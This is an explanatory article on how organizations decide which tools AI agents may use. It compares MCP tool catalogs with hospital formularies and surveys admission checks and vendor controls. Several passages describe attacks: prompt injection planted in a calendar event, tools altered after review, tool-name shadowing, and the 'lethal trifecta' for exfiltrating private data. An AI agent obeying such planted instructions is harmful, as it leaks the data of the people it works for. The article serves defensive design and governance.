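# Deciding which tools an AI agent may be given: approval, review and withdrawal

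## Agent tools, hospital formularies and the decision to admit

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task over many steps. It uses tools, which are functions it can call to read data or act in another system, for example to search a mailbox or change a customer's record. Organizations that run agents have to decide which tools the agents may use, on what conditions, and when to take a tool away.

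Hospitals have faced a similar decision about drugs for decades. In a US hospital, the pharmacy and therapeutics committee reviews drugs and maintains the formulary, a list of the drugs the hospital makes available, together with the rules for their use. The committee is a standing group of physicians, pharmacists, nurses and administrators. Professional guidelines describe its methods in detail, which makes them a useful comparison for agent tools, though a far from perfect one.

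### What happens when an agent connects

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems, as Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, recounts. By July 2026 developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post. (Automated builds fetch the same package over and over, so far fewer people stand behind that figure.)

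At the other end of an MCP connection sits a tool server, a program or online service that offers one or more tools. Some tool servers run on the user's own machine, such as one that opens local files. Others run on a vendor's computers and serve many customers at once. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* walks through an exchange with a server that offers weather reports:

1. The application that houses the agent sends the server a request named `tools/list`.
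2. The server returns its tools. Each has a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of its inputs. One entry in the example, `weather_current`, offers current weather anywhere in the world and takes a location and an optional choice of units.
3. The application merges the lists from all its connected servers into one registry and gives the model access to it.
4. During a conversation the model selects `weather_current` and fills in "San Francisco" and "imperial". The application sends these to the server as a `tools/call` request, gets back a line of text reporting 68°F and some cloud, and hands that text to the model.

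Until July 2026, an opening handshake came before all this. The current version has no handshake, so an application may send a call without any preliminaries.

The server's operator writes the tools' names and descriptions, and the model relies on them to choose which tool to call. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them automatically. It also recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but it uses the word "should", which in a technical standard leaves developers free to do otherwise.

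An operator can also add, alter or remove tools on the list at any time. The server can notify applications that have subscribed to such notices, but delivery is not guaranteed. In the weather example, the application may reuse its old copy of the list for five minutes. The tools listed may also depend on the caller's credentials, so a reviewer whose account has fewer permissions than a colleague's could see fewer tools.

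Operators can attach short labels, called annotations, to a tool, stating for example that it only reads data or that its changes are destructive. The specification requires applications to distrust these labels unless they come from a server the application trusts. The Model Context Protocol maintainers justify this rule in a March 2026 post by pointing out that an operator can label a tool read-only and still have it delete files (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

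### Admitting a server, allowing a tool, permitting a call

That exchange does not establish whether the organization wanted the server in the first place, which is the central complaint in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026). A security certificate proves that the application has reached the intended address, and a login authorizes the user to the server. Neither shows whether the organization permits its agents to use that server, or how sensitive the data they send to it is allowed to be. Metere is affiliated with Enclawed, a company whose product fills this gap, and so has a reason to describe the gap as wide. But MCP's documentation is consistent with that description. The application collects the tools of every connected server, and the standard lets the application's developers decide what the model does with them.

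Metere's team wanted its agent to use Google's server for Gmail, and was willing to let it list labels, search threads and draft messages. Connecting in the obvious way would also have given the model every other tool on the server's list, including any added later, such as a hypothetical tool for deleting every message. This case involves three separate decisions that people often treat as one.

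Admitting a server means letting agents connect to a service such as Google's Gmail. Allowing a tool means letting them use one of that server's functions, such as search, while another, such as delete, stays blocked. Permitting a call means letting a particular agent perform a single action, such as sending a specific draft to a specific address. An organization's catalog is the list of tools its agents may use. Admission is the decision to add a tool to that catalog, and it covers both the server and the individual tool. A check at the moment of the call is a runtime permission.

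Anthropic's products have separate controls for who gets a tool and how it may be used. According to Anthropic's course for administrators, the owner of an organization's account adds a connector, which is a link to another application, and chooses which groups get it. Each member normally has to connect their own account as well. If the connector offers the option, the owner then sets its write and delete tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Blocking them all makes the connector read-only, while "Needs approval" leaves the decision until the agent tries to use the tool. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has similar rules that let a tool run, ask the user to confirm, or refuse outright. It checks the refusal rules first.

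Approving a tool and approving a single call to it require different knowledge. A person confirming a call can read the address on a draft email but cannot tell from a dialog box whether the vendor stores mail securely, and whoever vetted the vendor six months ago has not seen the draft. In practice, much of this is decided with one click. The Model Context Protocol maintainers observe that most applications treat installation as the sign of trust and draw no finer distinctions. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* states that anyone running Claude Code can connect any server they choose unless an administrator intervenes.

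### How the formulary grew from a list into a system

The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP) publishes the standard US guidance on formularies. In *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System*, Ciccarello, Leber and colleagues (2021) define a formulary as a continually updated list of available medications and related information that represents the judgment of clinicians who have reviewed the evidence. They define the formulary system as the ongoing process by which an organization sets its drug-use policies and identifies the drugs that are most appropriate, safe and cost-effective for its patients.

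Drug lists long predate formulary systems. According to the guidelines, the US military drew up rudimentary lists as early as the Revolutionary War, but *Lecture 2—What Is a Formulary, Anyway?* (Parrish, 2018) dates the military lists to the 1940s. Hospitals took up the idea more widely in the 1950s, and late in that decade ASHP's minimum standard for hospital pharmacies called for a formulary system. In one modest early use, hospital policy let pharmacists dispense a generic equivalent when a physician prescribed a brand-name drug, because the physicians had consented in advance. ASHP and the American Hospital Association issued joint statements on the legality of formularies, and the national associations of physicians and pharmacists later helped revise those statements.

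Two changes in 1965 put outside pressure on hospitals to have a formulary. Medicare, the new federal health insurance for older Americans, made formularies a condition of payment, and the body that accredits US hospitals, now the Joint Commission, began to require an active pharmacy and therapeutics committee. Donovan Ward, president of the American Medical Association, had opposed the Medicare provision before the Senate Finance Committee that May, as Rosenblatt (2015) recounts in *Docs, Key Senator Back Drug Coverage in Medicare Proposal*. Ward called it an "unnecessary restriction on the physician" and warned that hospitals in the same area might end up with different lists. He argued that approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of a drug as safe and effective protected patients enough, and that review by a hospital committee was unnecessary.

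Ward lost that argument, and federal rules still give the committee a role. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a hospital's medical staff must establish a formulary system "to assure quality pharmaceuticals at reasonable costs", and FindLaw's *Condition of participation* (2025) has the same wording. Under the Social Security Administration's *Drugs and Biologicals* (2022), an inpatient drug can qualify for Medicare payment either because it appears in one of several standard reference works or because the hospital's committee has approved it. The committee's approval does not replace the regulator's, however. Except for certain cancer drugs, Medicare does not pay for an investigational drug even when a hospital committee has approved its use.

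After the 1965 requirements, formularies were still typically no more than lists of what the pharmacy stocked, Ciccarello and colleagues write. They became more widely accepted after studies in the 1980s described the clinical and economic value of well-designed formularies, first in hospitals and then in outpatient care. Today's formulary also includes guidelines, decision aids and policies on who may use a drug and how, and the hospital builds the committee's decisions into its electronic health record. A company whose catalog is a page of approved servers on an internal wiki is roughly where hospitals were in the late 1960s.

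A modern hospital also separates three decisions that agent software tends to merge. The pharmacy department selects suitable manufacturers, the committee reviews the medicines, and a clinician decides what each patient receives. In Parrish's example, the formulary might rank the antibiotics most likely to prevent infection after bowel surgery, but the clinician still decides the treatment and may add another drug if the patient has a history of smoking, alcohol abuse or cancer. Connecting an agent to a server with all its tools switched on is like admitting a manufacturer's entire range to the formulary because the manufacturer is reputable.

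### Hospital lists and insurers' lists

A hospital's formulary governs which drugs its pharmacy routinely stocks and its clinicians order for patients in their care. Insurers also keep formularies, but theirs govern which drugs a plan will pay for, mostly for patients at home. A patient may have a higher copayment for some drugs and pay the full price for others. For expensive drugs, which Parrish puts at more than $1,000 a month, many plans require prior authorization, meaning that the insurer must agree before it pays. An insurer's list can also change from year to year. Optum Rx's *2026 Medicare Comprehensive* formulary states that it has changed since last year and that existing members should check it for their drugs.

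Bargaining shapes insurers' lists too. Pharmacy benefit managers, which often administer these lists, sign contracts in which a manufacturer offers incentives in return for a larger share of the market. A manufacturer with many products may bundle a sought-after drug with others. In the 1990s Merck and Eli Lilly bought pharmacy benefit managers to sell more of their own brands.

Evidence about one kind of list therefore transfers poorly to the other. A study of an insurer's formulary partly measures how patients respond when a drug costs them more, and an agent has no copayment. Insurers have also tended to process claims without knowing the diagnosis, which can make it hard for them to judge outcomes, whereas a hospital can observe its patients directly. A tool catalog is closer to the hospital's list, because the organization that chooses the tools also runs the work and deals with the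 results. Parrish suspected that insurers' formularies might be more cost-efficient than hospitals', but conceded that no data existed to verify this.

### The cycle from request to withdrawal

Hospitals manage drugs in a cycle that can also work for agents' tools. Ciccarello and colleagues want hospitals to have written policies for most of that cycle.

1. Request. A clinician asks the committee to add a drug and discloses any financial ties. The clinician, and never a company's representative, should initiate and complete the application. For agent tools the request would come from a team that wants its agents to do something new.
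2. Evidence file. Staff write up the case in a standard format, which for a drug is the monograph. It gives references for its factual statements and marks opinion as opinion.
3. Decision. The committee adds the item or rejects it.
4. Conditions. A condition of use limits who may use an admitted item, where, or for what. In Anthropic's course a fictional company, Pluto, gives every group read-only access to its drive and wiki but lets only the engineers' agents write to the ticket tracker. An exception works the other way and permits an item that is not on the list, for a stated need.
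5. Monitoring. The hospital tracks adverse reactions and errors and evaluates how clinicians actually use the drug.
6. Re-review. The committee looks again at whole classes of drugs, and revises its policies at set intervals or when new information appears.
7. Withdrawal. The committee takes the item off the list and the organization ends its use.

A conflict of interest can arise at almost any of these points, because anyone who requests, reviews or decides may have a financial or other tie that could bias them.

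These are a professional society's recommendations, and committees' actual practice is less certain. Parrish, who had sat on and chaired many of these committees, said in 2018 that formulary decision-making was still not widely understood or studied, and that most committees work by consensus of opinion.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Both settings have more products than any user can examine, which is the problem that gave rise to formulary committees. Parrish traces the prominence of expert panels partly to changes in how industry produced and marketed drugs. Agent tools are similarly multiplying. In the Model Context Protocol release post, a Microsoft vice president credits the standard with letting one of the company's platforms scale from dozens of integrations to thousands.

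Sellers have an interest in which products are approved. Drug companies have courted committee members with research support and speaking engagements. A tool vendor has more direct influence because it writes the description that both the reviewer and the model read. Users are poorly placed to judge the products themselves. Patients depend on informed intermediaries to choose their drugs, and an employee who connects a server sees little beyond a name and a few lines of text. If GitHub is a guide, few employees restrict an agent's access on their own initiative. About 17% of users turn on its read-only mode, although some of the others surely need write access.

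The likeness is much weaker when it comes to what a committee has approved, because a tool can change overnight under the same name, while a drug keeps the composition it had on the day of the vote. Metere describes a server that shows a harmless definition when the application asks for the list of tools, then alters it before the call. An operator can also rewrite the code behind a remote tool without changing its description, and even a careful comparison of old and new lists would not reveal the change. Approval therefore covers only the tool as it stood at the time of review, so monitoring and re-review need to matter more than they do for drugs.

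A US hospital committee also chooses among drugs that the FDA has already approved, which gave Ward's 1965 objection its force. No comparable authority approves agent tools. The nearest substitute is screening by a directory, a list of tools that a vendor or public registry offers to many organizations. Anthropic checks connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but it states that it does not security-audit any MCP server. A company that adopted Ward's position and relied on an earlier review of a tool might be relying on one that never took place.

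The deepest difference between a tool and a drug is that a tool can give instructions to the agent that uses it. The model reads a tool's description and results in the same stream of text as its instructions. Language models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably tell the user's from an attacker's. The Model Context Protocol maintainers cite a demonstration in which researchers planted instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. The agent had a calendar server and a tool for running code on the local machine, which together were enough for an attack. The calendar server need not have been at fault, since it only passed on what a stranger had written, and a review of its code would have found nothing wrong.

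Drugs can be dangerous in combination, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires hospitals to keep information on drug interactions available to their professional staff. With tools, the combination can matter more than any single item. The software developer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker who controls one piece of that content can trick the model into reading the private data and sending it out. Users routinely mix tools from several servers in one session, so the risk depends on the whole session and can't be found in any single server's file. A committee that considered a mail search, a web reader and a message sender at three separate meetings could approve each on good grounds and still give its agents all three capabilities.

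## What the catalog lists and how the list is enforced

An organization that wants its agents to search Gmail can list that permission in its catalog in several ways, from broad to narrow. The entry could name Google as a trusted vendor, Google's Gmail server, one version of that server, the search tool alone, or the search tool only when the support team uses it to find a customer's earlier messages. Narrower entries give agents fewer abilities that nobody has considered, but take more work to write and maintain.

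### Choosing the unit

A vendor entry is the broadest kind of entry. It covers products the vendor has not released yet, so adding one means trusting the company's future judgment. A server entry is narrower, but it allows every tool the operator lists, including those added later.

An entry for a single version works best for software that the organization runs itself. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a reference architecture for agents that manage Kubernetes, an open-source system for running applications across many machines. In that design, every tool server comes from an internal registry, carries a signature, and has an entry tied to a fingerprint of its exact contents, so an altered copy doesn't match. A company can't do this with Google's Gmail server because it runs on Google's machines.

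Hospitals mostly approve a drug without specifying its manufacturer. According to Ciccarello and colleagues, the pharmacist chooses among generic versions that the FDA considers bioequivalent, and the committee does not have to approve each one. The committee looks more closely at drugs with a narrow margin between an effective and a harmful dose. It also decides on biosimilars, which closely resemble an existing biological drug but are not generic copies of it. Leaving the manufacturer open saves a lot of work, but it depends on a regulator's finding that the products are equivalent. Nobody makes such findings for agent tools. Two servers may each offer a tool called `search_threads` and have nothing else in common, so a general catalog entry for "mail search" would be a poor idea.

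Confusing names are a problem for both drugs and agent tools. Hospitals check even new generics for names that look or sound like those of other drugs. Metere describes "tool-name shadowing", in which a malicious server registers a tool under the same name as a trusted one and receives calls meant for the trusted one. Podala Narasimha's design rejects confusable names at registration.

Metere's team chose to list individual tools in the catalog. The Gmail entry is a closed list of reading and drafting tools, so the application refuses a call to `delete_everything` and would also refuse a harmless tool that Google added next month. The alternative is to admit the whole server and block the tools that look dangerous. This takes less upkeep but leaves every future tool available until someone notices it.

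A still narrower entry would cover a tool only for a given use. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes that a tool's entry record its version, the inputs it accepts, the kind of side effects it has, its rate limits and what to log. A separate grant then states which resources an agent may touch with the tool, the permitted range for each input, the hours during which the grant is valid, and whether a person must approve. For example, a grant might let an agent draft mail only to addresses inside the company, and only until the end of the quarter. This is a design proposal, and most of the products described below offer only parts of it.

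### Metere's admission check, step by step

Metere's system combines the tool list with a check on the server. The server's operator publishes a short statement at a fixed web address, giving the server's identity, its publisher and the most sensitive class of data the server is cleared to handle. A signer digitally signs the statement, and anyone with the signer's public key can verify the signature. The application that runs the agent keeps a "trust root", a list of the keys it accepts and the levels of sensitivity each key's owner may vouch for. The stricter edition of the software locks this list at startup so that an attacker who takes control of the agent can't add a key.

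The healthcare scheme ranks public information 0, internal information 1, protected health information 2, sensitive health information 3 and embargoed research 4. A server may handle work only if it is cleared to a level ranked at least as high as the level the work requires. An agent working with ordinary patient records therefore needs a server of rank 2 or higher.

The application goes through the following steps and refuses at the first failure:

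1. It fetches the statement and confirms that the file is well formed and describes an MCP server.
2. It confirms that the statement has a signature and names a signer, then looks for that signer in the trust root. An unknown or expired key fails.
3. It checks the signer's authority for the level claimed. A supplier whose key covers only internal data can't vouch for a server that handles patient records, even with a perfectly valid signature.
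4. It verifies the signature. The level is part of the signed text, so anyone who raises it afterwards breaks the signature.
5. It compares the server's level with the level the work requires.
6. If the statement lists the web hosts for which it is valid, the application checks that the server is at one of them.
7. When the agent calls a tool, the application looks for the tool's exact name on that server's closed list and checks the server's clearance again. A server with no entry receives no calls at all.

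The application logs the connections it allows or refuses and the tools it refuses. Each record is cryptographically linked to the previous one, so an auditor can detect a later deletion. The open edition runs the same check on the server but only issues a warning if the check fails, so the application can still proceed.

Google publishes no such statement for Gmail, so Metere's company connects through a small extension that it signs itself, which skips the check of the server's statement. Although Gmail prompted the design, the protection there comes from the company's own decision to connect and from the closed list of permitted tool names, which blocks deletion. According to Metere, no public MCP server publishes a statement yet because no standard exists for one. An organization can adopt such a list today without waiting for that standard.

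Metere, whose company supplies the system, also ran the tests. The core suite has 48 tests, all run against simulated servers. In one group, the application refused 31 disguised tool names, such as `list_labels; delete_everything`, without sending anything over the network. In another, it accepted two valid statements and refused 12 faulty ones. Metere then used a small language model, Llama 3.2, to generate attacks comprising 27,025 distinct tool names and 14,378 distinct forged statements, and the software refused them all.

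These totals are less informative than they look, because the software accepts only an exact match, so thousands of wrong names repeat the same test, and the model had no private key with which to forge a signature. The attacks in the core suite, also written by a language model, were more useful. They exposed a fault in an earlier version, which did not tie a statement to a particular host, and Metere added step 6 in response. In a live run against Google's Gmail server, the software let the permitted call through and stopped the forbidden one beforehand.

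None of these tests measured what an attacker could do with the permitted tools. A planted instruction could still lead the agent to search the mailbox for passwords and copy them into a draft, since the search and draft tools are both on the list. Metere leaves such misuse for other components to handle. The design also gives each server a single clearance level, so it can't clear a search tool for public data and a sending tool for restricted data on the same server. It has no online channel for revoking a compromised signer's key.

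### Two kinds of list at GitHub

GitHub has offered administrators two ways to restrict the servers that its coding assistant, Copilot, may use. It announced the first in November 2025, in *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview*. An enterprise hosted its own registry of approved servers, but the default setting, "Allow all", made the registry only a list of recommendations. If administrators changed the setting to "Registry only", VS Code blocked unlisted servers, but Visual Studio displayed the registry and still let every server run.

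GitHub now recommends a centrally managed settings file. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* describes the registry as a public preview that is "not prioritized for development", and gives the matching method as a weakness. The registry recognizes a server by its name or ID alone. A developer can therefore edit a configuration file so that an unapproved server carries an approved name. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* adds that strict prevention of installing unlisted servers is not yet available. (The 2025 announcement had said that VS Code checked a remote server's address as well as its name.)

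The newer control became generally available in August 2026, according to GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026). Administrators write a list of allowed servers, a list of denied servers, or both, and can identify a server in three ways:

- By web address, for a remote server. The software first converts addresses to a standard form, so that a variant spelling does not get around the rule.
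- By the exact command and arguments that start a local server. If the command includes a version number, the entry holds developers to that version.
- By name, which GitHub offers as a convenience and "not a security control", since users can rename servers.

If the software can't read or verify the policy, it blocks the server. When several layers of policy apply, a server has to pass all of them. The denied list takes precedence, so an enterprise can allow every server under one web address except a single endpoint, as in an example from Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), administrators keep the settings file in a GitHub repository. This gives them a history of changes to the list with no extra effort.

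Even the stronger list contains only servers, and none of its three matching methods can identify an individual tool. An enterprise that allowed the Gmail server's address would therefore need another control to block deletion. The new lists also don't cover every editor. In August they applied in the Copilot app, the command-line version and VS Code. The weaker system, the registry, has at least some support in Eclipse, JetBrains and Xcode through pre-release versions of Copilot. A company whose developers use several editors may therefore have to run both systems, and neither controls agents from other vendors.

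### What administrators control in Claude, ChatGPT, Microsoft and Google products

The other large vendors have different defaults. Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities* and OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* cover their business plans. Microsoft describes Agent 365, its system for managing agents. Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* covers the servers Google runs for its own cloud services.

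| Product | Starting position | Who opens access | Control within a server or app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Team and Enterprise | Connectors off until someone enables them | An owner, or on Enterprise a custom role with rights over connectors | Allow, ask or block, tool by tool |
| ChatGPT Business | Apps on | Workspace administrators, for everyone at once | Read and write actions, for apps that support it |
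| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | A selected set on in new workspaces; later apps generally off | Workspace administrators, by role if they wish | Read and write actions, for apps that support it |
| Microsoft Agent 365 | An agent has no access to a server until an administrator consents | IT administrators | Scoped permissions for each agent |
| Google Cloud's own servers | Services MCP-enabled, but each caller needs a permission to call tools | Administrators of access policies | Allow or deny by tool name or read-only status |

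Defaults matter most to organizations that never review them. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's combined Google Drive tools for documents, sheets and slides are on by default for the Business plan and off for Enterprise. Two companies on different plans could therefore start with different catalogs without anyone at either company choosing the difference.

Claude's controls are the most fine-grained of these, which makes them easy to misread. On Enterprise plans, an administrator can set a permission level for each tool in each role. Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans* gives the example of a role for Jira, a system for tracking work, with the search tool set to "Needs approval" and every other Jira tool set to "Blocked". If a member with that role asks for a new ticket, Claude replies that it has no tool for that, because the software hides blocked tools from the model.

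A member with two roles gets the more permissive setting for each tool, so blocking a tool in one role has no effect if the other allows it. According to Anthropic, the software then compares the result with the organization-wide policy and applies the stricter of the two. Only that policy can reliably block a tool for everyone. When Anthropic turns this feature on for a customer, existing custom roles start at "Always allow" for every connector so that nobody loses access. New roles start at "Needs approval".

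These controls do not cover connectors that a member runs locally, and some rely on labels that outsiders supply. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks, members by default have to approve write-capable tools for each task. A tool is exempt only if its connector labels it read-only. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* notes that most custom connectors don't label their tools, so members have to approve all of those connectors' tools. If a connector falsely labels a tool read-only, the tool could write data without the member's approval.

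ChatGPT administrators can choose in advance whether to enable all new actions an app gains, only those that read data, or none. Choosing none is close to Metere's closed list, but it does not disable actions that are already enabled. For some apps, administrators can also restrict content, for example by blocking particular shared drives or excluding email with certain sensitivity labels. The settings for when ChatGPT asks for approval apply to conversations. For what OpenAI calls Workspace Agents, the person who builds the agent decides which actions it can use and when it asks for approval, so part of the decision passes from the administrator to the builder.

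In Microsoft's system, blocking a server blocks it for every user and agent. For permitted servers, Microsoft advises deciding separately on each combination of server and agent, and warns that blanket permissions increase the damage if someone compromises a single agent. In documentation from the spring of 2026, Microsoft said that the administrators' page for these tools was limited to customers in its Frontier program and that the control for allowing or disallowing servers was still rolling out.

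Google Cloud can rely on its read-only labels more than most, because it runs the servers that the labels describe. Its *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* shows how to bar agents from tools that change data across an organization, a folder or a project. These controls do not affect servers that others run. They replaced an earlier list of allowed MCP services at short notice. Google Cloud's *Organization policy control of MCP servers deprecation* dates the announcement to February 17, 2026 and the shutdown to March 17.

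A company that uses Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot must therefore enter each decision three times, and the entries will not be equivalent. To allow Gmail but block deleting, for example, the company would use a setting on a tool in Claude and on an action in ChatGPT, but it could not express this rule in GitHub's list of servers.

### Conditions on a drug and conditions on a tool

Hospital committees can usually admit a drug with limits instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. Ciccarello and colleagues describe several such limits, which are meant to improve outcomes, prevent harm or reduce costs. Each has some counterpart for tools, though products support some much better than others.

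Under use criteria, the pharmacy dispenses a drug only to patients who meet stated conditions. The equivalent for a tool is a rule that decides case by case, usually by checking the inputs to a call. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a service are running. An agent can use it to add capacity at a busy hour or, by entering zero, to take the payment system offline. A list of permitted tool names can't allow the first use and block the second. In the Kubernetes design, a gateway between the agent and its tools sends the tool's name, its inputs and the identities of the agent and user to a policy engine, which refuses the call that enters zero. Kubernetes then applies an overlapping rule of its own, in case someone has bypassed the gateway with a stolen credential. Claude's allow, ask and block settings don't support rules of this kind.

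Restriction by specialty takes two forms. A hospital may let only oncologists order chemotherapy, much as role settings in Claude and ChatGPT Enterprise restrict who can use a tool. It may also require a specialist service to approve each use of a drug before the pharmacy dispenses it. Hospitals do this with some antimicrobials, because overuse breeds resistant organisms that endanger other patients. A tool for emailing every customer has a similar problem, since one team's overuse makes customers less patient with emails from other teams. The marketing department might reasonably want to approve each mailing. Claude's "Needs approval" setting does not allow this, because the approval request goes to the member whose agent is calling the tool.

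The same gap appears with the director's approval. Some hospitals require it when a prescriber wants an expensive drug for which the committee has found little or no role, or when the request falls outside the established criteria. The rule is useful because it brings in a second opinion from someone more senior. Podala Narasimha's gateway comes closer to this than a confirmation box does. It suspends the call and shows a human approver the requester, the reason, the exact inputs and a preview of the effect. The approval applies only to that call and expires, so the agent can't reuse it.

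A committee can also restrict a drug to certain places. Neuromuscular blockers, which paralyze muscles, may be limited to operating rooms and critical care areas, where staff have the necessary equipment and skills. For software, the natural equivalent is to restrict tools by environment. A company using Google Cloud's policies could limit agents to read-only tools in the project that serves customers and leave tools unrestricted in a test project, where a mistake would do little harm.

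Hospitals may keep sub-lists, called subformularies, for prescribers who are not physicians or for groups such as Medicare patients. The committee creates them through the same evidence-based process as the main list. GitHub lets an enterprise's teams add their own lists to a central baseline, if the enterprise permits it. Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization* describes piloting a connector by giving it to a single team's role.

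Sub-lists are more complicated for agents because both the agent and the person it works for have permissions. Podala Narasimha would allow only actions that both are permitted to take, so that a junior employee can't use a powerful agent to get at restricted records. Claude's connectors generally follow the member's own permissions in the connected service. A custom connector with a shared credential is an exception, because it gives access to everything the credential allows, whoever is using it.

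Hospitals enforce many of these conditions through the electronic health record. Ciccarello and colleagues want it to display dosing guidance and restrictions both when a clinician prescribes a drug and when someone verifies the order. They also want clinical guidelines to agree with the formulary, so that the hospital does not recommend a drug it has chosen not to stock. Agents also have written guidance. A ChatGPT plugin can combine an app with "skills", which are instructions for carrying out a task, and disabling the app may not remove the plugin or its other skills. An administrator who disables an app should therefore check the instructions that remain.

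### Observe, propose, act

Writing separate conditions for hundreds of tools would overwhelm most organizations. Podala Narasimha reduces the work by sorting tools into three tiers. "Observe" tools only read. "Propose" tools prepare a change for someone to review, such as a pull request, which is a suggested edit to the files that define a system. "Act" tools make the change directly. Deletion has a row of its own in the resulting rules, which also depend on the environment:

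| Kind of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges the change |
| Act | Automatic | Automatic, with notice to a person | A person approves first |
| Delete | A person approves first | A person approves first | Refused |

Staging is a rehearsal copy of the live system, and production is the live system itself.

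Gmail's tools fit the same scheme. Searching is an observe tool, drafting is a propose tool and sending would be an act tool. Metere's list includes reading and drafting tools but no act tools. Podala Narasimha recommends a propose alternative for every act tool. Most repairs could then go through a reviewed, reversible change, and the agent would need to interrupt people for permission less often.

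In a worked example, an alert reports errors in the checkout service of a payment system. One agent reads the logs and passes a summary to a second, which proposes restarting the service. A restart in production is in the act tier, so the gateway holds the call until the engineer on duty approves it. Kubernetes then checks the request against its own rules before carrying it out.

The observe tier carries more risk than its automatic approval suggests. An agent that can read can pick up private data and an attacker's instructions, which may be no longer than a line in a log file. Podala Narasimha's design addresses this by separating the agent that reads untrusted text from the one that plans changes, and by blocking both from the open internet. An organization that copied the table without these measures would automatically approve the access that many attacks start with. The tiers also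 depend on someone classifying each tool correctly, and that classification is part of the evidence file.

Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how many attacks the architecture stops or how much it slows the work, and leaves those experiments for later. He acknowledges that a rule can't determine whether a permitted restart is wise, and that people who must approve many calls grow tired of reading them. The paper's sample code also doesn't fully match its table. The table allows an agent to restart a service in development automatically, but the sample gateway policy has a rule for restarts only in production and refuses anything it has no rule for, so it would block that restart. This error is on the safe side, but Podala Narasimha lists drift between policies among the remaining risks and wants organizations to test their policies for consistency.

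## Screening before an organization sees a tool

A hospital's formulary committee can concentrate on whether its own patients need a drug because the FDA has already approved it based on the manufacturer's trials. Agent tools go through a looser series of checks by private operators. A developer may store the code on a public package site, describe the server in the official MCP registry, and submit it to directories run by AI vendors. Each operator checks something, but several leave checking the code to others.

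### The official registry

The MCP Registry is a public index of tool servers, backed by companies that include Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft. Each entry gives a server's name, description and location, but not its code. The location is either a web address or a package on a site such as npm, where developers share JavaScript code. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the entry for version 1.2.0 of a weather server points to an npm package called `weather-mcp`. Developers report all this information themselves, as Model Context Protocol (2025) explained when it launched the registry.

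A developer has to prove control of the server's registry name. GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* describes the steps. The developer writes the name into the package, then logs in to GitHub to use a name such as `io.github.username/server-name`. To use a name based on a company's web domain, the developer has to change the domain's settings. Only someone who controls the domain can do that, so a stranger can't publish under it.

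*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) reports that Slack had no official server at the time, but a public site for Python code offered two unofficial packages, `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`. The command to install them didn't show that they came from outsiders. A registry name would at least show a reader who knew to check the prefix that the publisher was a GitHub user and not Slack.

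A listing in the Model Context Protocol registry does not show whether a tool's code is safe or well written. Errico and colleagues, who work for companies that sell security and compliance products, say the registry requires no code review, security audit or malware scan, and they worry that users will take a listing as proof of vetting. The registry's documentation confirms the lack of checks. The registry leaves security scanning to the package sites that hold the code and to the directories that copy its entries, and applications are meant to use those directories instead of the registry itself. A company that builds its catalog directly from the registry misses any scanning those directories might do.

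The rules for removing entries are permissive too. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. They keep buggy servers, near-duplicates and servers with security vulnerabilities, so an entry may stay listed even after someone has found a security hole in it. The policy tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry's terms of service (Model Context Protocol, 2025) give no warranty and recommend evaluating each server before using it.

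When the maintainers remove a server, they mark its status as "deleted" but normally leave its record available to software that queries the registry. Directories may then drop the server from their own lists. Under the Model Context Protocol, they are expected to fetch new data regularly, for example once an hour. A company that downloaded the list once and never refreshed it would not learn of the removal.

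### Anthropic's two labels

Anthropic asks for more material from developers who submit to its directory: a test account with sample data, at least three working examples of use, documentation, and contact details for security concerns. A connector that collects user data or reaches a remote service also needs a privacy policy. Anthropic scans each submission automatically for compliance with its policy and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. It may then use software to select connectors "flagged as highly useful to Claude users" for a slower review, in which reviewers test whether each tool works. Developers can't apply for this review. Connectors that pass get a checkmark and the label "Verified".

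Anthropic's human reviewers therefore focus on the most useful connectors, which are not necessarily the most dangerous. This is a reasonable use of their time, since popular connectors reach the most people, but it is less helpful to a company considering an obscure connector that can delete its customer records. Anthropic warns that once a user connects a Community connector, its tools have the same capabilities and access as any other connector's. Claude can also recommend any connector in the directory during a chat, including Community connectors.

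Some listing rules make an organization's own controls more effective. Anthropic rejects a connector that offers a single catch-all tool, such as `api_request`, for both reading and changing data. The developer must split it, which lets an organization allow the tool that reads data and block the one that changes it. Anthropic also requires labels that mark tools as read-only or destructive, which most custom connectors lack.

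Other rules address manipulation of the model by requiring that a tool's description match what the tool does. The description must not contain hidden instructions, interfere with Claude's use of other tools, or send Claude elsewhere for instructions on how to behave. These rules cover only what the developer writes, so they would not have stopped the attack through a calendar event.

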